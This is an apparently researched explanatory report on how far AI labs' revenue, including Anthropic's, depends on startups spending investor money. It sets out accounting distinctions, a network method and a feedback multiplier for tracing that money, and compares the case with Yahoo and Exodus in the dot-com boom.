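# Investor-subsidised demand in AI services: how much usage revenue depends on startup funding

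## What does it mean for AI revenue to be subsidised by investors?

AI labs are companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025, and reached $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before they first offer shares to the public.

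Much AI revenue comes from people and firms that pay out of their own earnings. But startups also buy AI with money raised from investors, and a seller with rich backers can charge less than its service costs to provide and use their money to cover the loss. Critics call all such revenue "subsidised", but the word covers several arrangements that would not all end the same way if investors provided less money.

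### One payment, several companies

Suppose a programmer pays $100 for Cursor, an AI coding tool. Cursor is an application company, which means it builds its product on a lab's models and pays the lab to use them. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, drawing on work by the research group Exponential View, roughly estimates that $60 of the $100 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI. The lab then pays about $30 of that to a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, whose data centres run the models. The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia and others.

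The last step differs from the rest because cloud companies buy chips long before the programmer's $100 arrives. Chip sales therefore depend on what the cloud companies expect users to pay in later years. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, DeLong compares the about $30 billion that customers paid for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 with a build-out of about $100 billion.

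Labs usually charge application companies by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. Tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches private businesses. A coding task in which the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 would cost $2 plus $1, or $3.

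Individuals more often take a subscription. Anthropic's cost between $20 and $200 a month, with larger usage allowances at higher prices. Someone on the $200 plan who ran five of those $3 tasks every working day would use about $330 worth of tokens a month at list price (assuming the allowance stretched that far), while a colleague who ran ten in a month would use $30 worth. Under a flat fee, the seller bears the expense of heavy use, which the buyer would bear under metered billing. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run the agent tool OpenClaw on their flat fee and began charging them for it by the token. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding product, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

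Sacra puts metered sales at $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, with subscriptions making up the rest.

### Three arrangements under one word

**The customer pays with raised money.** A hypothetical startup raises $5 million from venture capitalists. It sells $200,000 worth of legal-drafting software a year and spends $1 million a year on tokens from an AI lab. The lab charges full price and may earn a good profit on the sale. In its accounts, the payment looks the same as one from a bank that buys tokens. This is investor-funded demand, and the money comes from the startup's investors, not the lab's.

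**The seller charges less than cost.** An accountant pays $20 a month for a chatbot out of her clients' fees, and serving her costs the lab $35. The lab's investors cover the other $15, so they subsidise the price she pays even though her own income doesn't depend on them. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech whom Tangermann quotes, thinks that AI companies can absorb such costs "as long as venture capital is flowing" and must otherwise pass them on. How far labs sell below cost depends on their margins, which are disputed. A subscriber may use more than her fee would buy at list price, but that doesn't show that the lab loses money on her, because list price is not the same as cost.

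Sometimes a supplier finances its own customer. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI lab, and the lab agrees to buy $1 billion of computing from the cloud company. The cloud company can then report $1 billion of sales that it in effect funded with its own money. This is called vendor financing. It is also called circular financing when the money returns to the investor as revenue.

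Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented one. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The commitment is about six times the investment, so most of the money has to come from customers or other investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, found another link in Amazon's accounts, a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

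Investors can also be customers. According to the same analysis, about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its shareholders, Microsoft and SoftBank. The percentage alone doesn't show whether money is circulating between OpenAI and its investors or two large firms are buying a product they want.

A single payment can involve all three arrangements. Suppose a startup spends $100 of its seed money on a coding tool that costs $120 to provide. The tool's maker covers the missing $20 from its own funding round and pays a lab, which rents its computers from a shareholder. Adding up the subsidies at each step would count some of the money twice, so tracing it through several firms requires a separate calculation.

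### Investor-funded does not mean unsustainable

Startups normally pay their wages and rent from money they have raised, but they are still real tenants. Some fail and move out, and others grow until their sales cover the rent.

Anthropic, for example, made its first commercial sales in 2023, $41 million in all, so anyone who sold it computing that year was selling to a company that depended on its investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that by the middle of 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that its cash flow for the half-year was positive by $3.9 billion. A supplier that had dismissed its 2023 orders as investor money would have misjudged the customer. The positive cash flow may not last, though, given how much computing Anthropic has promised to buy.

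So the source of a payment and its durability need separate tests. Usage is sustained if it would continue at a price that covers the cost of providing it, paid from the buyer's own sales or savings. A purchase fails this test if the buyer would cancel at that price, or would want to continue but could not pay without new funding. Four invented buyers show that the source of a payment does not determine its durability.

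| Buyer | Pays with investors' money? | Sustained usage? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital that pays a full-cost price from patients' fees | No | Yes |
| A startup with $3 million in sales and a $400,000 AI bill, which runs at a loss because it is hiring salespeople | Partly | Yes, if it could stop hiring and still pay the bill |
| A startup with almost no sales and a $1 million AI bill | Yes | No |
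| A profitable design agency on a $20 plan that costs $60 to serve, and that would cancel at $60 | No | No |

The hiring startup is hard to classify because its customer revenue and venture funding are mixed together, so there is no fact about which of them paid a given dollar of its AI bill. One can still ask whether its sales would cover the bill if the funding stopped. A purchase that fails this test this year may pass it in two years.

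Revenue at risk is a narrower idea. It is the revenue that would disappear over a stated period if startup funding fell by a stated amount. For example, a lab might sell $10 million a year to startups that pay entirely from raised money. If funding then halves, some of the startups have two years of cash and change nothing, while others cut their advertising first. If the lab's sales to the group drop by $3 million over the following year, $3 million was at risk from that fall, although all $10 million was investor-funded. A purchase counts as at risk when the buyer would cancel or reduce it because money had become harder to raise. This can include buyers who never raised any, such as a payroll firm whose clients are all startups. The design agency in the table is safe from a fall in startup funding until the lab's own investors lose patience and the lab raises its price.

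### What a revenue figure counts

Published AI revenue figures are not all of one kind, and the differences are big enough to swamp the effect of any subsidy.

Labs most often announce run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year. Recognised revenue, the figure in the accounts, is what the company earned over a period that has already ended. According to Karen Kwok at Reuters Breakingviews, cited by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. A lab with $1 billion of usage sales in the past four weeks and $200 million a month from subscriptions would have a run-rate of $15.4 billion, even if it had only started selling that quarter.

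Run-rate and recognised revenue differ widely when a company grows quickly. Anthropic reported a run-rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, roughly double the $4.585 billion in revenue it recognised for the year. A run-rate becomes a year's revenue only if customers keep spending at the latest pace, which is in doubt when some of them rely on money raised from investors. Recognised revenue is a firmer measure, but it also includes no information about where customers got their money.

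Industry-wide totals can also count the same money more than once. In the Cursor example, Cursor reports $100 of revenue, the lab $60 and the cloud company $30, which adds up to $190 of "AI revenue" even though the programmer spent only $100. Analysts can correct this by crediting each company with only what it keeps, which is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the lab and $30 for the cloud company. *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai, describes how Exponential View made this sort of correction across more than 1,000 companies. The result was $110 billion over twelve months, or $175 billion a year at the latest pace, according to Business Engineer.

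Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, counted only audit-quality revenue, removed double counting and arrived at $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion worldwide. The published estimates he compared range from $37 billion, for American companies' spending on generative AI, to $1.478 trillion, Gartner's figure for the whole AI market. Much of this fortyfold spread comes from differences in what the estimates include. Any figure for startups' share of AI revenue therefore depends heavily on which total is used.

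Labs also have a choice in how they report sales made through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models to their own customers and keep a cut. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, the lab can report $100 of revenue and a $16 expense (gross reporting), or just $84 of revenue (net reporting). Profit and cash are the same either way. The accounting rule depends on whether the lab is the principal, the party that controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product, or an agent. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic considers itself the principal and reports gross, while OpenAI reports only its own share of certain partner sales.

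The $16 is close to the true figure. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites Reuters calculations that Anthropic made $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google in 2025, 47% of its revenue, and paid them about $351 million for it. Subtracting those payments would have lowered that year's revenue by nearly 8%, which fits the 6–10% that a person familiar with the company's finances gave Axios. OpenAI has complained to its investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars. On a run-rate of $65 billion, 6–10% is indeed $4 billion to $6.5 billion, but that explains only a modest part of the gap between the two labs, which was about $25 billion at the time.

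### The worry and the reply

Critics fear a loop in which growing AI revenue attracts investment in AI startups, which spend a good part of the money on tokens and so increase the labs' revenue. The labs announce the growth and raise money at a higher valuation. Earlier investors record a gain, which encourages them and others to fund more startups. Even if everyone in the loop reports honest figures, revenue could rise for years without a matching rise in what people outside it will pay, and a fall in funding would reverse the cycle.

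Parts of this are easy to observe. When Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round in May 2026, it also reported that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion, and Willison remarked that the company habitually does this. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly on its Anthropic shares. A reversal would also hurt more than in most industries. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of that however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their spending with little or no notice.

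None of this establishes how much AI revenue investors subsidise through startups. The subsidy would matter little if startups without sales of their own supplied a twentieth of a lab's income, but it would be central to understanding that income if they supplied half.

Defenders of AI revenue argue that funded companies are the first buyers in any young industry because they have no old systems to replace and their investors pay them to try things early. They would therefore expect many early customers to be startups, even in an industry that lasts. They can also point to rising retention and contract sizes in *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025), which the corporate-card company Ramp based on its customers' spending records. Barely half of the businesses that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribers at the end of that year, compared with more than 80% in 2024. The average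 contract grew from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025. However, the share of businesses paying for AI slipped to 43.8% in September 2025, which Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian thought might be temporary.

These are good signs that buyers find the products useful, but weaker evidence about whether revenue depends on investor funding, because a startup with plenty of venture money also renews its contracts and signs bigger ones until the money runs out. The argument about young industries has a similar weakness. Funded startups were also early buyers in the dot-com boom, and Yahoo's advertising revenue fell sharply when their money ran out. The two sides disagree about how many of today's funded buyers will be able to pay from their own sales before investors stop funding them.

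## How does investor money become AI revenue, and how can its share be calculated?

Suppose an application company has $100 million of sales in a year and spends $150 million. It covers the $50 million difference, called its burn, with money from a funding round. Of the $150 million, $60 million goes to an AI lab for tokens and $90 million to staff, rent and everything else. How much of the lab's $60 million came from investors?

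Since sales and raised money are mixed together in the company's accounts, the investors' share of the AI bill depends on which income the analyst matches with which bill. If sales cover the AI bill first, investors paid none of it, since the $100 million in sales exceeds the bill by $40 million. If every bill is paid from the same mix of money, investors paid $20 million, because burn makes up a third of all spending. If burn covers the AI bill first, investors paid $50 million and sales covered the other $10 million.

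| Rule | Investor-funded part of the AI bill | The company above | A startup with $2m of sales, $10m of burn and a $5m AI bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales pay for AI first | Bill minus sales, or zero if sales are larger | $0 | $3m |
| Shared in proportion | Bill × burn ÷ (sales + burn) | $20m | $4.2m |
| Burn pays for AI first | The smaller of bill and burn | $50m | $5m |

The rules give nearly the same result for the small startup, since it has few sales to assign, but different results for companies with both large sales and large losses.

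**Sales first** is the right rule for judging whether a company could keep its AI if the funding stopped. A coding tool stops working when its maker stops paying for a model, so the maker would pay the lab before its advertising agency. But the rule can understate the company's dependence on investors, because it assumes the company could cut its other costs from $90 million to $40 million and still make $100 million of sales. If it needs $70 million of engineers and servers to keep those customers, it has only $30 million left for a $60 million AI bill.

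The **burn first** rule fits AI spending that exists only because the company raised money. Suppose a company broke even until it launched a free version of its product, then raised $50 million to pay for the free users' tokens. Investors paid for those tokens. But applying the rule to all of a lab's customers gives an upper limit on the investor-funded share of its revenue, not a best guess.

**Proportional sharing** is the method to use for totals. It assigns $20 million of investor money to the $60 million of AI costs and $30 million to the $90 million of other costs, which adds up to the $50 million burned. The sales-first rule assigns zero to both, which leaves the investors' money out of the total, while burn-first assigns $50 million to each and counts it twice. However, proportional sharing is only a bookkeeping convention and doesn't show what the company would do without its investors.

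### Money that passes through several firms

Startups often sell to other startups. A company that makes AI software for customer support might pay its whole token bill out of sales and still depend on venture capital, because its customers do. The lab that sells it tokens then receives investor money that has already passed through one or more other companies as revenue. *AI交易裂缝扩大*, by 许, traces one such chain from the investment firm Coatue to Cursor and on to Anthropic, whose revenue in turn supports the value of Coatue's Anthropic shares.

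To count such money, start with one equation for each firm:

xᵢ = eᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the share of firm i's cash inflow that originally came from investors, either directly or through other firms. The share that comes directly from investors is eᵢ. The share that comes from firm j is wᵢⱼ, and only the fraction xⱼ of that originally came from investors.

Suppose firm B gets 60% of its inflow from investors and the rest from self-funded customers, meaning those who pay out of their own earnings. Its investor share is 0.60. Firm A gets 30% from investors, 40% from B and 30% from self-funded customers, so its investor share is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.54. If a lab earns half its revenue from A and half from self-funded hospitals and banks, 15% of that revenue comes from money A raised itself. Adding the investor money that reached A through B brings the total to 27%. Both figures exclude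 the lab's own funding rounds, which aren't revenue.

With thousands of firms, the equations have to be solved together. Put the investor shares in a column x, the direct shares in a column e and the payments between firms in a table W. Then x = e + Wx, which rearranges to

x = (I − W)⁻¹e

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The solution can also be written as a sum, e + We + W²e + …, in which the successive terms are money straight from investors, money that has passed through one firm, money that has passed through two, and so on. Economists call (I − W)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. They normally use it to work out how much steel, say, an economy needs once the steel inside its machines and supplies counts too.

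The matrix is useful when money moves in a loop. If A becomes a customer of B, and B now gets 60% of its inflow from investors, 20% from A and 20% from self-funded customers, each firm's share depends on the other's. Solving the two equations together gives 0.72 for B and 0.59 for A, and the lab's full count rises from 27% to 29%. Loops usually make only a modest difference, as here. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) calculates the Leontief inverse for four sectors joined in a ring, each linked to the next with weight α, and every entry contains the factor 1/(1 − α⁴). That factor is 1.07 when α is 0.5 and 2.9 when α is 0.9, so a ring has a large effect only if most of the money stays inside it at every step.

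In the extreme case where two firms have no income except each other's payments, the equations show only that their investor shares are equal, not how large they are, because no money enters from outside. This resembles round-tripping, in which two companies secretly agree to buy from each other so that both can report more revenue. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, points out that startups that sell to other startups can produce a little of the same effect legally and without colluding.

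Circularity and investor funding are different. *Circular Directional Flow Decomposition of Networks* (2025) offers a method for splitting the flows in a network into a part that circulates in loops and a part that passes through. If a startup spends its seed money on tokens and none of it returns to the seed investors, the investor share of that spending is 100%, but it adds nothing to the circular part. Two profitable firms that buy from each other add a lot to the circular part with an investor share of zero.

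### What the calculation assumes

The equations apply proportional sharing to every firm, so each firm pays all its suppliers with the same mix of sales revenue and investors' money. If application companies pay labs from sales and use investors' money for advertising, the calculation overstates the share of the labs' revenue that comes from investors and understates that share for the firms selling the ads.

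It also assumes that startups spend all the money they raise in the same year. If a startup raises $200 million in January and sells $100 million of software during the year, two-thirds of its inflow comes from investors, even if it spends only $50 million of their money and banks the rest. Counting raised money in the year the company spends it is better, and lowers the direct share to one-third, as in the opening example.

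The table must account for every dollar a firm takes in, whether it comes from an investor, another firm in the table or an outsider paying with its own money. Each firm's investor share and self-funded share then add up to 100%. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015) uses a similar property in a model of banks that own parts of one another. Each column of its matrix sums to 1, so the network neither creates nor destroys value. If the AI table left out a venture fund's investment in a startup, some of the startup's spending would have no recorded source and its shares would no longer add up to 100%.

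Complete data of this kind don't exist. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), assembled from public documents, is the nearest thing to a table of who pays whom. It links Microsoft and OpenAI in 48 separate months, with investment in all 48 and a supply relationship in 39. It links Anthropic and Google in 44 months. Because it records relationships rather than dollar amounts, it can show which entries of W are above zero but not how large they are. It also omits undisclosed deals and over-represents famous companies.

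Headline totals are also little help, because W should include only cash that has been paid. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts the reported deals into signed or filed contracts, announced agreements, letters of intent and totals compiled by analysts, and puts the "circular web" figure of more than $800 billion in the last group. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* lists suppliers' loans to customers among the least transparent parts of AI finance, and its figure of about $200 billion for private credit is the author's estimate.

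### When revenue attracts more funding

So far we have treated the amount of investor money as fixed. Critics fear a loop in which AI revenue attracts more of it. *What Happened to Yahoo* (Graham, 2010) describes the same loop in 1998, when Yahoo's growing revenue helped persuade investors to fund startups, which then bought ads on Yahoo.

Suppose each extra dollar of AI revenue leads investors to put $2 more into startups, and startups spend 20% of the new money on AI. The dollar then brings back $0.40 of further AI revenue. That fraction, 0.4, is the loop gain. The $0.40 draws in $0.80 of funding and leads to another $0.16 of revenue, the next round adds about 6 cents, and the total approaches

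1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/(1 − 0.4) = $1.67

If customers outside the loop spend $60 billion a year, annual industry revenue settles at $60 billion ÷ 0.6 = $100 billion. The other $40 billion comes from startups spending investor money that the revenue attracted.

The multiplier is the same in a downturn. If outside customers cut their spending by $6 billion, startup funding falls by $12 billion, startups cut $2.4 billion from their AI bills, and so on until revenue is down by $10 billion. Revenue can fall further if investors become less willing to fund startups. If outside customers still spend $60 billion but investors respond to each dollar of revenue with $1 of funding instead of $2, the gain drops to 0.2 and revenue settles at $75 billion, a quarter lower.

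The multiplier rises steeply as the gain approaches 1. It is 5 at a gain of 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, so a small error in estimating the gain can double the answer. At a gain of 1 or above, revenue doesn't settle at any level. Each round is at least as big as the one before, and growth continues until investors can't or won't put in more money, or labs run out of chips.

A stronger loop also takes longer to play out. Counting the original dollar as the first round, five rounds produce 99% of the final effect when the gain is 0.4, but 41% when it is 0.9. If each round takes a year, a strong loop could look like ordinary growth for several years, and its reversal could take just as long.

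The $2 and 20% figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate. Better models raise both AI revenue and startup funding, so an analyst who attributed the whole connection between them to the loop would overestimate the gain. Investors may also pull out faster than they came in, which would make the gain larger when funding is falling.

The matrix formula divides up money that firms have already spent, so no share can exceed 100%. The multiplier looks similar, but it is a forecast of what investors and startups will do and has no upper limit.

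### Published models of similar loops

Economists have modelled related loops, but mostly ones that run through data centres and debt rather than startups' token bills. The closest model is in the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In this model, which the report credits to Rungcharoenkitkul, companies race to invest because they expect only a few winners, and they borrow and finance one another. The sector's surplus is its revenue minus capital spending and debt payments. The report compares a case in which AI earns its full expected revenue with one in which productivity is 50% lower and part of the financing between firms unwinds. The surplus shrinks as the race drives up spending, and in bad scenarios it can turn negative.

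In that model, trouble starts when the technology disappoints, whereas in the simple multiplier a fall in funding is enough to cause it. The two also define the loop differently. BIS counts financing as circular only when a cloud company takes a stake in a lab in exchange for the lab's promise to buy from it, so it excludes a startup's payments to a lab when the money comes from an unconnected venture fund.

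Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, studies the lasting effects of a boom. In his model, high share prices speed up investment in AI capital, which does work that people used to do. Income therefore shifts towards the owners of capital, who save more of it as they grow richer, and their saving eventually lowers the interest rate at which the economy can maintain a large stock of capital. There can be three steady states, with low, middling and high capital, and the middle one is a threshold. The economy never moves from the low state to the high one if investors price everything correctly, but a period of overvaluation can move it there if enough capital is in place before prices correct. If the correction comes too early, the economy returns to the low state.

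In the simple multiplier, by contrast, once the extra funding ends, revenue falls back to what outside customers spend, however long the boom lasted. Caballero gives a reason to doubt this, since a boom can change the economy it leaves behind. But his argument concerns the total stock of capital, his figures are illustrative, and the startups or labs of the boom years won't necessarily be the ones that profit in his model.

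Other accounts describe the feedback without calculating its gain. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the vendor financing between cloud companies and labs as a self-reinforcing loop. A cloud company that invests in a lab earns revenue from the lab's computing bill, whereas an ordinary investor would want to keep that bill down. The high spending then helps to justify a higher valuation for the lab at its next funding round.

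Hepp (2026) argues in *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* that the weak point is the long-term purchase contract. Lenders treat a customer's promise to buy computing almost as credit, so these promises raise company valuations, which lets companies borrow more to build data centres. If lenders come to doubt the promises, valuations and borrowing capacity shrink together.

The gain may also vary between countries. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* argues that Western AI companies depend on investors' confidence, so disappointing demand would force them to cut capacity, while Chinese state funding could continue regardless. In the simple multiplier, that would mean a lower gain in China.

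### Why the funded share is not the revenue at risk

If the company with the $60 million AI bill stops getting funding, the lab won't necessarily lose the $20 million that proportional sharing attributes to investors. The company may have savings to live on, or it may stop burning cash by cutting $50 million from staff and advertising, and go on buying just as many tokens. It might even buy more if it uses AI to do some of the work of the people it lets go.

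The lab can also lose more than the investor-funded part of its revenue. If the company closes, the lab loses the whole $60 million, including the part that came from sales, which is more than the investor share even under the burn-first rule. The lab may recover some of this revenue if the closed company's customers move to a rival coding tool that buys from the same lab. A takeover could preserve the revenue if the new owner pays the AI bill out of its own profits, or reduce it if the owner switches the product to a cheaper model.

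Revenue won with investors' money may also last because switching providers is expensive. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) think it most likely that switching costs will keep customers with the established alliances of labs and cloud companies, even when better products exist. But their scenario depends on model capabilities levelling off, which had not happened by late 2026.

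Estimating revenue at risk therefore requires three things that the funded share leaves out: how many customers will need new money within the period, how many of them will fail to get it, and what those will do about their AI bills. A hypothetical lab sells $1 billion a year to startups with an average investor share of 54%, so investors fund $540 million of its revenue. Startup funding then halves. Over the next year, startups that account for $300 million of the lab's sales need to raise money, and startups that account for half of those sales succeed. Of the other $150 million, a third comes from startups that close, a third from startups whose new owners keep paying, and a third from startups that cut their AI bills by 40%. The lab loses $50 million from the closures and $20 million from the cuts, for a total of $70 million.

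With a loop gain of 0.4, the $70 million loss would grow to about $117 million because lower revenue would deter further investment. That is still only about a fifth of the investor-funded total. Over three years the loss could be much larger, because more startups would run out of cash unless their own sales had grown enough to pay the bill.

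## How did startups' investor money become revenue in the dot-com boom?

In the late 1990s American investors put tens of billions of dollars into internet startups, or dot-coms. The startups spent much of the money on advertising, web hosting and servers, and the companies that sold these grew very fast. From 2000 the funding dried up. Because that cycle is over, one can check how much revenue the sellers lost when the funding stopped and how much they later regained.

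### What Graham saw at Yahoo

Yahoo ran a popular web portal, a free site with a directory, search, email and news, and made most of its money from advertising. The programmer Paul Graham worked there in 1998 and 1999, after Yahoo bought his startup, Viaweb. His two essays are the source of the loop described earlier between Yahoo's revenue and startup funding. In *What the Bubble Got Right*, Graham (2004) adds that an investment in a startup one quarter became Yahoo's earnings the next.

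Graham saw some of this first-hand. He recalls that Yahoo set up a page for pet owners to provoke a bidding war between three pet-supply startups that wanted to be its top sponsor. But he inferred the loop as a whole. He offers no evidence about why investors backed the startups, and no calculation behind his claim that half of Yahoo's earnings were "bogus". He believes nobody planned the arrangement, though he suspects some venture capitalists noticed it and took advantage.

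Graham says that big companies such as Procter & Gamble were overpaying for banner ads too, because they compared the prices with those of print. If he is right, some of the revenue that Yahoo earned from customers spending their own money was also unlikely to last.

### What Yahoo's figures show

Yahoo said in October 2000 that "pure-play" dot-coms, companies that did business only online, had supplied 47% of its advertising revenue in the second quarter and 40% in the third (CNNfn, *Yahoo! beats estimates*, 2000). In the fourth quarter, they bought a third of the ads on Yahoo.com (The Register, *Yahoo slashes forecasts*, 2001).

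That is roughly in line with Graham's "half", although he meant earnings and had left Yahoo before 2000. The investor-funded share was probably lower, since some pure-play dot-coms had substantial sales of their own. The figures confirm that startups' money reached Yahoo, but not that Yahoo's growth brought the startups their funding.

The table sets Yahoo's quarterly revenue beside US venture investment, in rounded totals from the MoneyTree survey, which differ a little between editions.

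| Quarter | US venture investment | Yahoo's revenue | Dot-com share of Yahoo's advertising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2000 | about $28bn | $231m | not disclosed |
| Q2 2000 | about $28bn | $273m | 47% |
| Q3 2000 | about $26bn | $296m | 40% |
| Q4 2000 | about $22bn | $311m | about 33% (Yahoo.com only) |
| Q1 2001 | about $13bn | $180m | not disclosed |
| Q2 2001 | about $11bn | $182m | not disclosed |
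| Q3 2001 | about $8bn | $166m | not disclosed |
| Q4 2001 | about $8bn | $189m | not disclosed |

Venture investment peaked in the first half of 2000 and Yahoo's revenue peaked at the end of the year, two or three quarters later. Startups with money in the bank could keep advertising for a while, and some ad contracts ran for up to three years. But the lag lasted only while funding was declining slowly. When venture investment fell by about 40% in the first quarter of 2001, Yahoo's revenue fell by about as much in the same quarter, though partly because the first quarter is always weak for advertising. The venture totals also exclude money that dot-coms raised by selling shares to the public, which had become much harder by the summer of 2000.

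Smaller sellers felt the change earlier. Internet advertising revenue fell 6.5% in the third quarter of 2000, its first quarterly decline, according to the *2000 Q3 Internet Advertising Revenue Report* from the IAB, the online advertising industry's trade body. Yahoo's revenue rose 8% in that quarter. CNNfn cites an estimate that nine sites received three-quarters of online advertising money, so anyone who judged the market by its leaders would have seen the trouble late.

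Yahoo's rising total also masked a fall in dot-com spending. Advertising and related services made up 87% of its revenue in 2000. If that share was the same in every quarter, dot-coms spent about $110 million with Yahoo in the second quarter and $90 million in the fourth, while other advertisers' spending rose from about $125 million to $180 million. On that estimate, dot-com spending had already fallen by about a fifth when Yahoo reported record revenue.

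### The signs that misled

In July 2000 Yahoo's managers said that financially weak dot-coms supplied only 10% of its revenue, and that it had kept all of its top 50 advertisers and 98% of its top 100, according to CNNfn's *Yahoo! beats the Street* (2000). Later that year Yahoo turned away ads from some weak companies, according to Pinsent Masons' *Luke warm reaction to Yahoo financial results*. Yahoo reported that 93% of the third quarter's top 200 advertisers were still buying in the fourth, up from 85% a quarter earlier, but its revenue fell by two-fifths in the next three months.

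Advertiser retention was a poor guide because it didn't show how much advertisers spent. Yahoo's *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report for 2001, gives about 6,025 advertisers in 2000 and 5,825 in 2001, a drop of only 3%. But average spending per advertiser fell from about $161,000 to $92,000.

Yahoo's managers saw that dot-coms were a problem but underestimated it. Kleinbard (2001) reported in *Yahoo! sees weak 2001* that Yahoo expected revenue of $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion that year, with 75–80% of it from customers other than pure-play dot-coms. That implies at least $900 million from those customers alone. Yahoo's total revenue for the year was $717 million.

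### Why Yahoo lost more than its dot-com revenue

Yahoo's revenue rose from $592 million in 1999 to $1,110 million in 2000, then fell to $717 million in 2001. Revenue from advertising and related services fell by $430 million, or 44%, in 2001. If dot-coms had supplied 40–45% of that revenue in 2000, losing all of them would have cost Yahoo about $390 million to $435 million. Many of them were still advertising in 2001, so other customers must also have bought less or paid lower prices.

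Yahoo blamed the weak world economy first, then smaller commitments and lower prices, and then internet companies' "diminished access to capital markets". It did lose big corporate advertisers, going from 32 of the Fortune 50, the largest American companies, at the end of 2000 to 25 by the following October, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). One can't cleanly separate these causes, because the collapse of the dot-coms contributed to the weak economy and left Yahoo with ad space that it had to sell more cheaply.

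Yahoo's advertising prices fell sharply in 2001. Readers viewed 43% more Yahoo pages a day in December 2001 than a year earlier, excluding the Japanese site, whose revenue Yahoo didn't count as its own. Based on averages of the December figures, Yahoo earned a little over $4 in advertising revenue per thousand pages in 2000 and about $1.50 in 2001. The fall fits Graham's view that everyone had been overpaying, but a slump in demand would also have lowered prices.

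Others thought the high prices were justified. In late 2000 Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quoted a professor named Aron as saying that Yahoo could charge far more than other sites because its system was so good at showing people the right ads. But Graham recalls that the pets page was the closest Yahoo came to targeting in his time there. Aron also predicted that traditional companies would replace the dot-coms as advertisers, which they eventually did, but not in time to prevent the fall.

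Unlike the lab in the earlier worked example, Yahoo probably lost more revenue within a year than startups' investors had been funding. Startups can easily cut advertising because their products work without it, and venture funding fell by well over half.

### Hosting and servers

Exodus Communications ran data centres where other companies rented space and network connections for their servers. Its sales rose from $12.4 million in 1997 to $818 million in 2000, and nearly 40% came from web-based businesses, according to *Exodus Communications Inc*, an encyclopedia entry. When Exodus was much smaller, Fellows put the dot-com share at 40%, down from 80% shortly before. Some investor money also reached Exodus through Yahoo, which kept its main web servers with Exodus and another company and so spent part of what startups paid it for ads on hosting.

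Exodus's customers seemed to be growing more committed. The Motley Fool's *Mass Exodus* reported that yearly revenue per data-centre customer had nearly tripled since the end of 1997, to $299,000, and cited this as evidence that growth didn't depend on new clients. But in 2001 eWeek's *Changes at Exodus Under Scrutiny* quoted a customer who had come to remove his equipment. He said half the data centre was empty, when a year or so before it had been "busting at the seams".

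Yet when Exodus went bankrupt, its revenue was well above the previous year's. Management expected up to $315 million in the second quarter of 2001, according to InformationWeek's *Exodus Communications*. At that pace, annual sales would have been about 50% higher than in 2000, although some of the increase came from GlobalCenter, a competitor that Exodus bought in January 2001. Exodus ran into trouble because it had built and hired for sales of more than $2 billion and had borrowed over $3 billion. About half of its capacity was unused, the price of floor space was falling, and the $70 million to $80 million of operating cash flow that analysts expected for the year would not cover the interest.

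Exodus lost $583 million in that quarter, more than half of it in restructuring charges. Chief executive Ellen Hancock blamed the "vast majority" of customer departures on the economy and the customers' own financial pressures, Tech Monitor reported. Exodus signed 264 new customers in the same quarter. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 26 September 2001, after 17 straight quarters of double-digit growth. Hancock's successor, William Krause, admitted to "over-expanding in some areas in advance of demand" in the press release attached to Exodus Communications' *Form 8-K* (2001).

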